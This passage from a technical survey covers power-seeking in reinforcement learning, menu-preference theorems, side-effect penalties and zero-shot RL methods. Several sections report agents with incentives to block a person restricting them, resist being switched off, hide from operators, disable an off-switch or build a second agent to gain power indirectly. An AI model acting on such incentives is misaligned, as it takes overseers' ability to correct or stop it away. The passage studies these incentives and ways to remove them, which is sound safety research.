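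The last example involves hints that designers add to a reward to speed up learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to do this without changing any optimal policy, called potential-based shaping. Turner and colleagues mention shaping as a reason why someone might know an agent's environment but not its exact reward. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

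γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(This attaches some reward to moves as well as states, a small extension of the model used so far.) Over a whole path, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels and only −Φ(s) remains, where s is the first state. Every policy's return from s changes by this same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. But the optimal value of s falls by Φ(s) for every reward function, so its average optimal value also falls by Φ(s).

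With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the average optimal value is 5 at the head of the single branch and 7.25 at the head of the triple branch. If the triple branch's head has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of 0, the average optimal value at the triple branch's head drops to 4.25, below that of the single branch. An agent at the start behaves exactly as before, because it now receives an extra reward of 2.7 for entering the triple branch, which makes up for the loss. But someone who compared only the values at the two heads and overlooked this extra reward would send a waiting agent to the wrong branch.

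Rescaling and shaping don't change the best policy for any task. So someone could watch an agent perform any number of known tasks perfectly and still not learn which branch its reward distribution makes more powerful. The agent's choices before it learns the task are more informative, and economists have studied what can be inferred from such choices.

### What a preference for options reveals

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considered a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. Economists call such a set a menu. For example, a person might book a restaurant months before choosing a dish there. In the fork, the single branch offers the menu {a} and the triple branch offers {b, c, d}.

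Kreps's theorem covers finitely many options and makes three assumptions about how the person ranks menus:

- The ranking covers all menus and is consistent.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain options to a menu gains nothing, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one gains nothing either.

Kreps proved that every such ranking has a simple form. There is a list of possible future tastes, each of which assigns a utility to every option, and the value of a menu is

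the sum, over tastes, of the highest utility that any option on the menu has for that taste.

If we treat the tastes as equally likely reward functions and divide by their number, we get the average optimal value of the menu. So anyone who satisfies the three assumptions chooses menus as if maximizing average optimal value for some reward distribution. Conversely, choosing menus by their average optimal value always satisfies the assumptions.

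The theorem excludes some ways of preparing. A person who fears temptation, or finds long menus tiring to read, may prefer a shorter menu. No reward distribution can account for that, because an extra option never lowers the best available reward. The theorem also excludes an agent that values each menu by its best option under the least favorable taste. Suppose the three possible tastes favor b, c and d respectively, each giving utility 1 to its favorite and 0 to the rest. Then {b} and {b, c} are both worth 0, so adding c to {b} gains nothing. By the third assumption, adding c to {b, d} should also gain nothing, but it raises the value from 0 to 1. For each menu alone, some least favorable distribution gives the right value, but no single distribution gives the whole ranking.

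When a ranking does satisfy the assumptions, many different distributions can explain it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who, with three options, always prefers the longer menu and is indifferent between menus of equal length. Two lists with no tastes in common can each explain these preferences. Here is one such pair, with the end states of the triple branch as the options.

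| End state | Single-favorite tastes (1, 2, 3) | Full-ranking tastes (1, 2, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| c | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| d | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |

With single-favorite tastes, menus of one, two and three options are worth 1, 2 and 3. With full-ranking tastes, they are worth 6, 8 and 9. The order is the same, so we couldn't distinguish the two lists by observing choices between menus.

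Such choices can't even show that the person is adding utilities. In another example from the same paper, a person multiplies the best utilities for two tastes and adds the best utility for a third. Adding the best utilities for a different list of tastes produces exactly the same ranking of menus.

Dekel and colleagues get further by letting menus contain lotteries, such as an even chance of c or d. In the fork, a lottery would be a slippery path that might end in either place. Suppose a menu has two options, b and an even chance of c or d, and we add a third, an even chance of b or c. With single-favorite tastes, the menu is worth 2 before and after. With full-ranking tastes, its value rises from 7.5 to 8, because someone with the second taste, who likes c best and b next, prefers the new lottery to both old options. So a person who would pay for the addition can't have single-favorite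 tastes.

Their theorem also assumes independence, which means that if one menu is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third menu in the same proportions. Some of the original axioms were too weak, and Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) corrected them in a note with the same title. They proved that a ranking comes from adding up the best utility each menu offers under each taste, with positive weights, exactly when it meets five conditions. The ranking must be consistent and continuous, satisfy independence, not rank all menus equally, and never place a menu below a smaller one that it contains.

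With lotteries, the set of possible tastes is essentially unique, as long as each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. If one person values extra options whenever another does, then the first person's tastes that favor flexibility include all of the second's.

The probabilities of the tastes remain unknown because doubling all the utilities of one taste and halving its weight leaves the value of every menu the same. We can infer only the product of how likely a taste is and how much it matters from menu choices.

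Separating the probabilities of tastes from their utilities requires other evidence. Ahn and Sarver also use the person's later choices from the menu, which she makes after learning her taste. If she picks b from {b, c, d} a third of the time, then tastes that favor b occur a third of the time, and the value she puts on having b available shows how much b matters to her when she has those tastes. They prove that her choices between menus and her later choices from them together determine both the probabilities and the utilities, provided she correctly anticipates what she will choose.

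Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, instead lets the choice among menus depend on outside information. In the published version, *Contingent Preference for Flexibility* (2013), information changes how likely each taste is but not the utilities under that taste. A weather forecast might make a taste for soup more likely without making soup better for someone who wants it. How the forecast changes a person's choice of menu is then evidence about her beliefs.

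A single choice of menu leaves out two features of Markov decision processes. First, an action may lead to different menus by chance, and Nehring (1999) extends the theory to cover this. Second, the agent may choose a menu in each of many periods. Krishna and Sadowski study this case in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, for a person whose taste for immediate consumption is uncertain. Their formulas are Bellman equations, which are also used in reinforcement learning and define the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it.

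These theorems show that it is a weak claim to say a readiness objective maximizes average optimal value for some distribution. For plain menus, any objective qualifies if it ranks them consistently, never penalizes extra options and meets Kreps's third condition. Naming the distribution is a much stronger claim, because the distribution also determines which gambles the agent should take. Suppose an agent can have either a guaranteed choice between two end states or a coin toss that leaves it with either one end state or a choice of three. With independent uniform rewards, the agent should take the guaranteed pair, which is worth 2/3, over the coin toss, which is worth 5/8. If exactly one of the four end states is the goal, each equally likely, both are worth 1/2 and the agent should be indifferent. An objective that scores the pair and the coin toss equally therefore can't be average optimal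 value for independent uniform rewards, even if it always prefers a choice of three end states to a single one.

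## Rewarding an agent for staying able to do future tasks

Some training objectives include an explicit reward distribution. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) start with the reward for an agent's current task and add its average optimal value for the next task, with every state equally likely to be the next goal. They wanted to prevent side effects, meaning damage that the task doesn't require. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, and its designer can't list every such accident in advance. But someone may later want the robot to put flowers in that vase, so a robot also rewarded for staying able to do future tasks has a reason to walk around it.

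### The future-task reward

At each step of its current task, the agent computes an extra reward as follows:

1. It draws a possible next task at random. Each task is to reach one goal state.
2. It estimates how many steps N it would need to reach that goal from its present state, using the best policy. The task scores γ^N, or 0 if the agent can't get there.
3. It repeats this for several tasks and averages the scores.
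4. It multiplies the average by β, the weight that the designer gives to future tasks, and by a factor D. This factor is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't.

The extra reward in state s is therefore

β × D × the mean, over goals g, of V*_g(s).

The mean is an average optimal value for the single-goal distribution, although here the agent collects the goal's reward only once, on arrival.

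The factor D reflects the earlier assumption that a task stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, unless the agent reaches a terminal state first. The next task starts wherever the agent is. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to β times a weighted average of the visited states' average optimal values, where each state's weight is the probability that the next task begins there. This is the earlier problem of an agent that learns its reward at a random time, except that the agent now has a known task to do until then.

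In the fork, any of the seven states can be the next goal. With γ = 0.9, the averages are:

| State | Goals still reachable | Average optimal value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | All seven | 0.86 |
| Head of the single branch | Itself, a | 0.27 |
| Head of the triple branch | Itself, b, c, d | 0.53 |
| Any end state | Itself | 0.14 |

If the current task ends at the head of either branch, the triple branch yields 0.26β more, and the agent takes it unless the current task gives at least that much more reward for the single branch. If the task instead continues until the agent reaches an end state, D is only 0.1 at the branch head and the difference shrinks to 0.026β. As before, the triple branch helps only if the next task arrives before the agent reaches an end state.

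The agent would be best prepared if it never left the start. Suppose it can wait there, and its current task gives a reward of 1 for reaching b. Going straight to b is worth 0.81 + 0.25β, while waiting forever is worth 0.86β, so if β is above about 1.3, the agent never does its task. Krakovna and colleagues tried several values of β and chose the highest at which the agent still completed the current task.

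### The incentive to interfere

Suppose the agent is at the head of the triple branch with nothing to do, and a person is about to lock the doors to c and d. Locking them would reduce the agent's average optimal value from 0.53 to 0.27. The agent can prevent this by standing in her way. It would gain the same 0.26 that made it prefer the triple branch, because the extra reward depends only on what the agent can reach, not on who restricts its access. Blocking her is also a power-seeking action in the formal sense.

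Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They define it relative to a baseline policy, which is what the agent does by default, such as doing nothing. The incentive exists if, with the reward for the current task removed, some other policy earns more extra reward than the baseline policy.

The smallest example has two states. By default, the agent moves from the first to the second and can't return. Staying in the first state earns more reward unless the second is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be the next goal (ten times when γ = 0.9). Being switched off is a similar one-way move, and the future-task reward gives the agent a reason to resist that too.

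### Comparing the agent with its default

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the beginning for as many steps as the real agent has taken. For each possible goal, both agents then head for it, and the first to arrive waits for the other. The score is γ raised to the number of steps the slower agent takes to get there. In a deterministic environment, this equals the smaller of the two agents' optimal values, so the real agent loses reward if it falls behind the reference agent but gains nothing by getting ahead.

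With this correction, the agent has no reason to stop the person from locking the doors. The reference agent does nothing and loses access to c and d, so the real agent earns 0 for these goals whether or not it blocks her.

The proof for deterministic environments is short. The larger of the two step counts is never below the reference agent's own count, so no policy can earn more than the reference agent would if paired with a copy of itself. An agent that follows the baseline policy earns exactly that amount. (The proof gives every step the weight 1 − γ, so strictly it covers only runs that never reach a terminal state.)

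For a very patient agent, the corrected reward is the average optimal value over only those goals that the baseline policy leaves reachable, with all other goals counting as 0, so it no longer measures power. If the default in the fork is to wait at the start, every goal counts and the triple branch still earns more. If the default is to take the single branch, the only goals that count are that branch's head and *a*, and an agent that takes the triple branch gets no extra reward. The choice of baseline policy can therefore reverse which branch earns more.

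The guarantee doesn't extend to environments with chance events. Suppose a visitor breaks the vase in 10% of runs and the next task needs the vase. If the real and reference agents face separate chance events and the real agent does nothing, both vases survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the real agent guards its vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so it gains by interfering. Krakovna and colleagues suggest exposing both agents to the same chance events, which would make the probability 0.9 either way, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

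They tested the method in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent interferes if it takes the dish away. In the others, the agent can break a vase or push boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of these acts per episode. "Reversibility" is an older reward for staying able to return to the starting state. It is equivalent to a future-task reward whose only possible goal is that state.

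| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

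The set of possible goals matters in the box worlds because the agent can't finish its task there without doing something irreversible. An agent rewarded only for reversibility loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to be careful with the boxes. With many possible goals, it can still lose reward by being careless. The neural network, which estimates the value of any state for any goal, made the method feasible with three boxes but prevented only about two thirds of the side effects.

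### Penalizing gains as well as losses

The corrected reward doesn't pay the agent for gaining power, but it doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power to complete its current task either. Attainable utility preservation, the method behind the conservative agent of 2019, does. For an action A in state s, it subtracts

λ × the mean, over auxiliary rewards R_i, of |Q_i(s, A) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|.

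Here Q_i(s, A) is the highest expected return for R_i if the agent starts with A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The original version also divided by a scale factor.) The three methods treat the agent's options as follows:

| Method | Agent closes an option | Agent stops someone else from closing one | Agent gains a new option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future-task reward | Loses reward | Gains reward | Gains reward |
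| Future-task reward with baseline | Loses reward | No effect | No effect |
| Attainable utility preservation | Loses reward | Loses reward | Loses reward |

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues explain why an agent should be penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Their example is an agent that expects to be switched off if it does nothing. If only losses counted, the agent could hide from its operators without penalty, since hiding preserves its abilities. Counting gains makes the penalty for hiding large, because the agent can do far more than it could if switched off.

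They tested this in a grid world with an off-switch. A version that looked several steps ahead left the switch alone, while a version penalized only for losses disabled it. An agent using relative reachability, an earlier measure that penalizes only losses in the states an agent can reach, also disabled it. In deterministic environments, the corrected future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so an agent using it would probably disable the switch too.

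Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved from these tiny worlds to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbors, and the agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers separately measure how much it disturbs green cells unrelated to its task.

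SafeLife has far too many states to give each its own random reward, so the auxiliary reward came from a neural network instead. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximize it, then trained on its real task with the penalty. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

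| SafeLife task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary reward worked. The researchers' explanation is that destroying patterns lowers optimal value for many reward functions at once, so almost any of them can serve as a warning. If so, a single reward can stand in for an average over many. But the penalty worked poorly with four or eight auxiliary rewards, although using more had helped in the original grid worlds. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. On the last two tasks in the table, a cruder penalty for any change from the initial state led to fewer side effects than theirs, but the agent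 also earned less reward.

Researchers disagree about what default to compare the agent with. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, while the future-task method compares the agent with one that has done nothing since the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues give an example against the first approach. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The method penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would also leave the vase to break, so the agent has no further reason to shut the door.

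The second approach can make the agent undo its own work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. By default the vase would fall off and break, so after collecting its reward the agent may put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is safe. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off, since it keeps receiving reward after the task is done. They also point out that some tasks have no clear finished state, and that doing nothing isn't always a safe default. An agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing.

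Even an agent penalized for gaining abilities could get power indirectly. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent could build a second agent and let it gain power instead. The penalty measures only what the first agent can do, so it may miss the second agent's gains. Naiff and Goel add that a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world a great deal while keeping all its old abilities, which undermines measures that count only losses of ability.

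Later work has mostly used attainable utility preservation as one part of a larger system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts it for agents that can't observe everything, and ranks it below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the attainable values with scores from several overseers, which makes the penalty usable for language-model agents.

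### Counting what others can do

All these methods consider only the agent's own abilities. A robot that can step over a box loses nothing by leaving it in a doorway, even if a person in a wheelchair can no longer get through. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward an agent for the value that others can expect after it has finished. When the agent reaches a terminal state s, it receives an extra

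γ × α × the mean, over value functions V, of V(s).

The value functions can belong to other people or machines with different abilities, and they needn't assume optimal behavior. The coefficient α sets how much weight the agent gives them. Without discounting, the uncorrected future-task reward is the special case in which every V is one of the agent's own optimal value functions.

In one experiment, two agents share a workshop with a single key, and both need it to finish their jobs. The second agent follows a fixed policy. The first learns under a version of the reward that counts the second agent's rewards while both are working.

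| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's return | Second agent's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight slightly above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points to save the second agent 8, so the total doesn't improve.

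An agent that maximizes the average value for other agents can still leave one of them worse off. In another example, several agents will want to play with a doll after the first agent has finished with it. If the first agent maximizes their average value, it leaves the doll near most of them but farther from one. If it maximizes the value of the worst-off agent, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any of them would have to make is as short as possible. A third version caps each agent's value at its initial level, so the first agent isn't rewarded for improvements. In that version, the first agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

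Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the value functions and put different agents' rewards on a common scale. An agent may also put off finishing its task to avoid the penalty for harming others. They prove that this can't happen if future rewards aren't discounted, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and the agent always has a way to finish.

When an agent gives others a fixed weight, a large enough reward for its own task can still outweigh harm to them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a veto instead. In a small simulated world, an agent with its own task must also bring water to people who ask for it. A learned measure scores each action by how low the agent can guarantee to keep harm to the affected person, given what it could still do afterwards. If any actions meet a fixed threshold, the agent must choose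 from those, however large the reward for its own task. The measure covers only what the agent could still do for the person, so an action doesn't score better for leaving the agent able to do more for itself.

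## Zero-shot reinforcement learning with an explicit reward distribution

The future-task reward and its relatives score the states an agent reaches, whereas zero-shot reinforcement learning uses a reward distribution to train the policies the agent will follow once it has a task. The agent usually learns from a fixed set of recorded moves without rewards, and must then act immediately on whatever reward function it is given.

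### The loss and its lower limit

In most methods, a rule Φ turns the reward function R into a task code z = Φ(R), typically a list of fifty to a few hundred numbers. The agent has a policy π_z for every code and follows the one for the code computed from R. Pretraining has to produce both the rule and the policies.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proposes training such an agent directly for the average return by which researchers test it. The designer doesn't know the test tasks, so she chooses a reward distribution D in their place and minimizes

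loss = −(the mean, over R drawn from D and over start states s₀, of the return of π_z from s₀ for R), where z = Φ(R).

Suppose first that the code can be as long as necessary. The lowest possible loss then follows in three steps:

1. No policy can earn more than V*_R(s₀) from s₀, so the loss can't fall below minus the mean of V*_R(s₀) over R and s₀.
2. If the code is the reward function itself, every R can have its own optimal policy. The loss then reaches this limit.
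3. Averaging over R first turns the limit into minus the average optimal value of the start states, averaged over those states.

A perfectly trained agent therefore attains the power that its start states offer. In the fork with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, an agent that picks an end state at random has a loss of −5 at the head of the triple branch, and pretraining can lower it to −7.25. At the head of the single branch, the loss starts at −5 and training cannot lower it. Because the designer fixes the start states, training never lowers the loss by giving the agent a better starting position.

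*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2023 experiment with simple simulated bodies in which one method, forward-backward representations, achieved about 80% of the score of agents trained on each task separately, on tasks it had not seen before.

### Codes that describe only part of the reward

A reward function contains more information than a short list of numbers can hold, so *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the encoding as necessarily approximate. Some reward functions will have the same encoding, so the agent must follow the same policy for all of them.

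Within a group of reward functions that share a code, the agent is in the same position as one that never learns its reward. The best policy for that code is therefore the optimal policy for the mean of the group's reward functions (Ollivier's proposition 2).

If all reward functions have the same code, the agent earns what it would earn without any information. If each has its own code, the agent earns the average optimal value. Any other way of assigning codes gives a result between these two.

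Suppose an agent at the head of the triple branch learns the reward of b and nothing about c and d. The mean reward is still 1/2 for each of c and d, so the agent should go to b if its reward is above 1/2 and to c or d otherwise. The reward of b is above 1/2 half the time, and it then averages 3/4. The agent's expected reward is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8 per step. The table gives the result for this code and some others.

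| What the code reveals | Expected reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| The exact reward of b | 5/8 |
| Whether b or c pays more | 2/3 |
| The exact rewards of b and c | 17/24 |
| Which of b, c and d pays most | 3/4 |
| All three rewards | 3/4 |

Telling the agent the reward of b, however precisely, helps it less than one yes-or-no answer about b and c. Telling it which end state is best helps as much as describing the whole reward function. A code needs to distinguish reward functions only if they have different optimal policies.

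With a fixed code, the best attainable return is still an average optimal value, but for another reward distribution, in which each reward function has been replaced by the mean of its group. If the code reveals only b's reward, b's reward in this new distribution is uniform, and c and d always pay 1/2. Extra options are worth less there, which can change the ranking of states. Add 0.2 to the reward of a, so that the single branch pays 0.7 on average. The triple branch is better for an agent with a full description, which earns 0.75 there, but worse for one that knows only b's reward and earns 0.625. (If pretraining also chooses the code, the best code may depend on the start state, and then no single distribution has to fit them all.)

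Proposition 2 also implies that the best policies don't hedge. If b gives a reward of 0.4, the agent commits to c or d, although either might give less. An agent that could observe its rewards as it went would often do better to try several places before settling on one. Zero-shot reinforcement learning doesn't allow this, and Ollivier recommends other methods when people can't fully specify the reward at the start.

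### Four reward distributions and their dependence on the data

Ollivier shows how to minimize the loss for four kinds of reward distribution, chosen because they assume little about the tasks. All four depend on the data the agent learns from. In what follows, ρ(s) is the share of recorded steps at state s.

| Distribution | Rewards | What the data determine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | Normal with mean 0, independent in every state | Variance at s is 1/ρ(s) |
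| Temporally smooth | Normal with mean 0, similar in states that follow one another | Which states follow one another |
| Single goal | 1/ρ(s) at one state s, 0 elsewhere | State s is the goal with probability ρ(s) |
| Scattered goals | Several such goals, each with a random positive or negative weight | As for a single goal |

In each case, all states have the same mean reward, so POWER and average optimal value agree, and the single branch of the fork can never rank above the triple branch. Other comparisons depend on the data.

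White noise gives states that are rare in the data highly variable rewards, so the option to choose one is valuable. Suppose one branch leads to three end states that each make up 25% of the data, and another leads to two that each make up 5%. The rewards have a standard deviation of 2 in the common states and about 4.5 in the rare ones. The highest reward averages 1.69 among the three common states and 2.52 among the two rare ones, so the branch with fewer options has more POWER. The order would reverse if the three states were rare and the two were common. White noise is the reward distribution from the geometry of empowerment, with the training data as the reference distribution, so it has the same advantages and drawbacks when somebody splits a state.

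The smooth distribution makes a reward function less likely the more it changes from one recorded step to the next. It also favors small rewards, with a positive constant α setting how strongly. If the data shows a robot that keeps walking from one corner of a room to another, then with α = 0.1 the rewards of the two corners have a correlation of 0.95, so choosing between them is worth little. If the robot had instead spent half its time standing in each corner and the data contained no walk between them, the rewards would be independent, and the second corner would count as an extra option even though the room was the same.

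For single goals, the two effects of the data cancel. A state that makes up 1% of the data is the goal 1% of the time, but its reward is then 100. In the fork, POWER is therefore the number of end states the agent can reach, 1 on the single branch and 3 on the triple branch, as long as the data include all four. Ollivier scales rewards this way because, in a continuous space, the chance of hitting one exact point is usually zero, so a goal with an ordinary reward would be worth nothing. But the scaling also affects which states count as powerful. If every goal had a reward of 1, and a made up 70% of the data and b, c and d together made up 20%, the single branch would have POWER 0.7 and the triple branch 0.2.

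Scattered goals are an intermediate case between single goals and white noise. If the weights are normally distributed and the total is divided by the square root of the number of goals, the rewards approach white noise as that number grows.

A designer who can't choose between reward distributions may mix them, for instance by picking one at random for each training step. The average optimal value for the mixture is the weighted average of the separate ones, so the scale of the rewards in each part matters here too. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (FRE) had already used a mixture in 2024. It combined random goals, random weighted sums of the numbers that describe a state, and the outputs of small random neural networks. Half of the goals were states that came later in the same recorded run, so FRE, too, gave more weight to what the data collector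 happened to do next. Ollivier objects that nobody knows how sensitive performance is to such choices.

### Successor features and white noise

Many methods have no explicit reward distribution, the best-known example being successor features. A feature is a number for each state, such as a robot's height or speed. Given a new reward function, the agent uses ordinary least squares to find the weighted sum of features that best fits the reward, and takes the weights as its code z. A policy's successor features are the discounted totals of each feature it will accumulate. Summing these totals with the same weights gives the policy's return for the fitted reward, so the agent can evaluate a policy on a new task without trying it out. It then follows the policy that is best for the fitted reward.

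By proposition 2, this is the right policy only if the fitted reward has the same best policy as the mean of all the reward functions with that code. That holds when the part of the reward that the features miss averages zero over those functions. Ollivier proves that it always does with white noise, because the part that the features capture is then independent of the part they miss, so the code contains no information about the missed part.

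The fork shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the only feature is 1 at b and 0 elsewhere. The fitted weight is then b's reward, and the fitted reward at c and d is 0. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, b always looks better than c or d, so the agent always goes to b and earns 1/2 on average. The agent could have earned 5/8 with the same code if it had assumed a mean reward of 1/2 at c and d, which it knew nothing about.

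Single goals cause a less obvious failure. If b, c and d have feature values 1, 2 and 3, the fitted weight is positive whatever the goal is. The fitted reward is therefore always highest at d, and the agent reaches its goal only when the goal is d. Yet the three goals give three different weights, so an agent with policies trained for single goals could recognize the goal from the code and reach it every time. The loss comes entirely from treating the fitted reward as the expected one.

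For the smooth distribution, the agent can still use a weighted sum of features, but it must compute the weights with a different formula that also compares how the reward and the features change from one step to the next.

### Forward-backward representations and VISR

Forward-backward representations learn the features from the environment instead of requiring someone to choose them. They split a policy's long-run visits to states into two factors, F and B. F depends on the present state, the action and the code, while B depends on the state visited later. The product of F and B gives how often the agent will visit that later state. B also supplies the features from which the agent computes its code.

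Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that if this factorization were exact, the agent would have an optimal policy for every bounded reward function. It would reach the lower limit of the loss for every reward distribution, so nobody would have to choose one. An agent with limited capacity must represent some visits poorly, and the training objective determines which. Ollivier calls this a different kind of implicit prior, closer to a model of the world than to a distribution over tasks, and argues that a designer who knows D should optimize the features for D instead.

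VISR (variational intrinsic successor features), a method from 2019, turns out to be much closer to an explicit choice. Its designers wanted to learn a varied set of skills, and they derived it from mutual information between codes and visited states. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code z at random.
2. Train π_z on the reward given by the features weighted by z.
3. Run π_z and note which states it visits.
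4. Adjust the features so that this reward becomes higher in those states.

Ollivier shows that, under white noise, the zero-shot loss is minus the average of that reward over codes and visited states, up to a constant factor. So VISR nearly maximizes average performance over white-noise tasks, although nobody designed it to. The match is not exact because VISR gives every code and every state's feature list the same length, while the exact loss requires a distribution of codes that adjusts to the features. Ollivier also proposes estimating a policy's occupancies from recorded data, whereas VISR obtains them by running the policy.

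### Why dense rewards can give narrow features

In the VISR loop, a feature grows in the states that its policy visits, which strengthens the policy's incentive to visit them. Ollivier calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and works out its end result in a simple case with one feature and Gaussian rewards, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and barely discounts future rewards. The best feature is then positive at one state, negative at another, and zero everywhere else.

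The triple branch shows why. Let the rewards of b, c and d be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the code be a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The mean reward of each end state, given the code, is its weight times the code. When the code is positive, the agent should go to the state with the largest weight, and when it is negative, to the state with the smallest. Its average reward comes to

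0.40 × (largest weight − smallest weight).

| Weights on b, c and d | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.41, 0.41, −0.82 | 0.49 |
| 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.56 |
| No code, all rewards known | 0.85 |

The best code compares b with c and ignores d. An agent trained this way never needs to learn the route to d and would do equally well on a branch with only b and c. Including d therefore adds nothing to what the agent can attain, although it adds a good deal to POWER.

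The effect persists with smoother rewards, but the two states are further apart, because the agent learns little from checking a second state if its reward is nearly always similar to the first state's. Single goals don't have this problem, since one number can label every goal uniquely. That is one reason Ollivier suggests mixing dense rewards with goals. Another possible remedy is to penalize policies whose return varies a lot between tasks. Under white noise, this discourages policies from concentrating their time in a few states, but Ollivier isn't sure how to train successor features with such a penalty.

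Ollivier's *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) studies the opposite extreme, an agent that must stay very close to the behavior in its training data. For such an agent, the same features are best for Gaussian rewards, single goals and scattered goals, which the paper calls surprising. This happens because, when the agent can change its behavior only slightly, its gain depends on the reward only through products of rewards at pairs of states. With the scaling by 1/ρ(s), white noise and single goals have the same averages for all such products. Goal-seeking and dense tasks therefore require different features only when an agent is free to depart from its data. Many practical methods fall between the two extremes because they penalize unfamiliar actions more mildly.

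### Which methods do best on test tasks

Ollivier's proposal includes no experiments. The recent comparisons are between whole methods, which differ in how they learn as well as in their reward distributions, so they are weak evidence about priors.

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, with 65 tasks from DeepMind Control and OGBench. The DeepMind Control tasks reward a simulated body for walking, jumping or moving to a target, and their data cover the environment well. In the OGBench tasks, the agent has to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks, and the data cover less of the environment. The last row of the table comes from *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026), which uses the same tasks.

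| Method | Source of the features | DeepMind Control, average return out of 1,000 | OGBench, success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplacian | Functions that change slowly along recorded paths | 591 | 14.8% |
| RLDP | Predicting the next states | 610 | 27.1% |
| HILP | Number of steps between states | 620 | 38.0% |
| Forward-backward | Long-run visits | 648 | 39.0% |
| TD-JEPA | Predicting where its own policies lead | 661 | 38.0% |
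| Sparse-TD-JEPA | The same, with few features active in each state | 714 | 48.4% |

HILP and the Laplacian method perform similarly on the DeepMind Control tasks, but HILP succeeds more than twice as often on the goal tasks. The kind of task could explain this, since HILP builds its features around getting from one state to another, but so could the difference in data. Within OGBench, the ranking varies by environment. On a maze whose data came from exploration, forward-backward representations succeeded 52% of the time and Sparse-TD-JEPA 27%. When moving a single cube, HILP succeeded 74% of the time and Sparse-TD-JEPA 46%.

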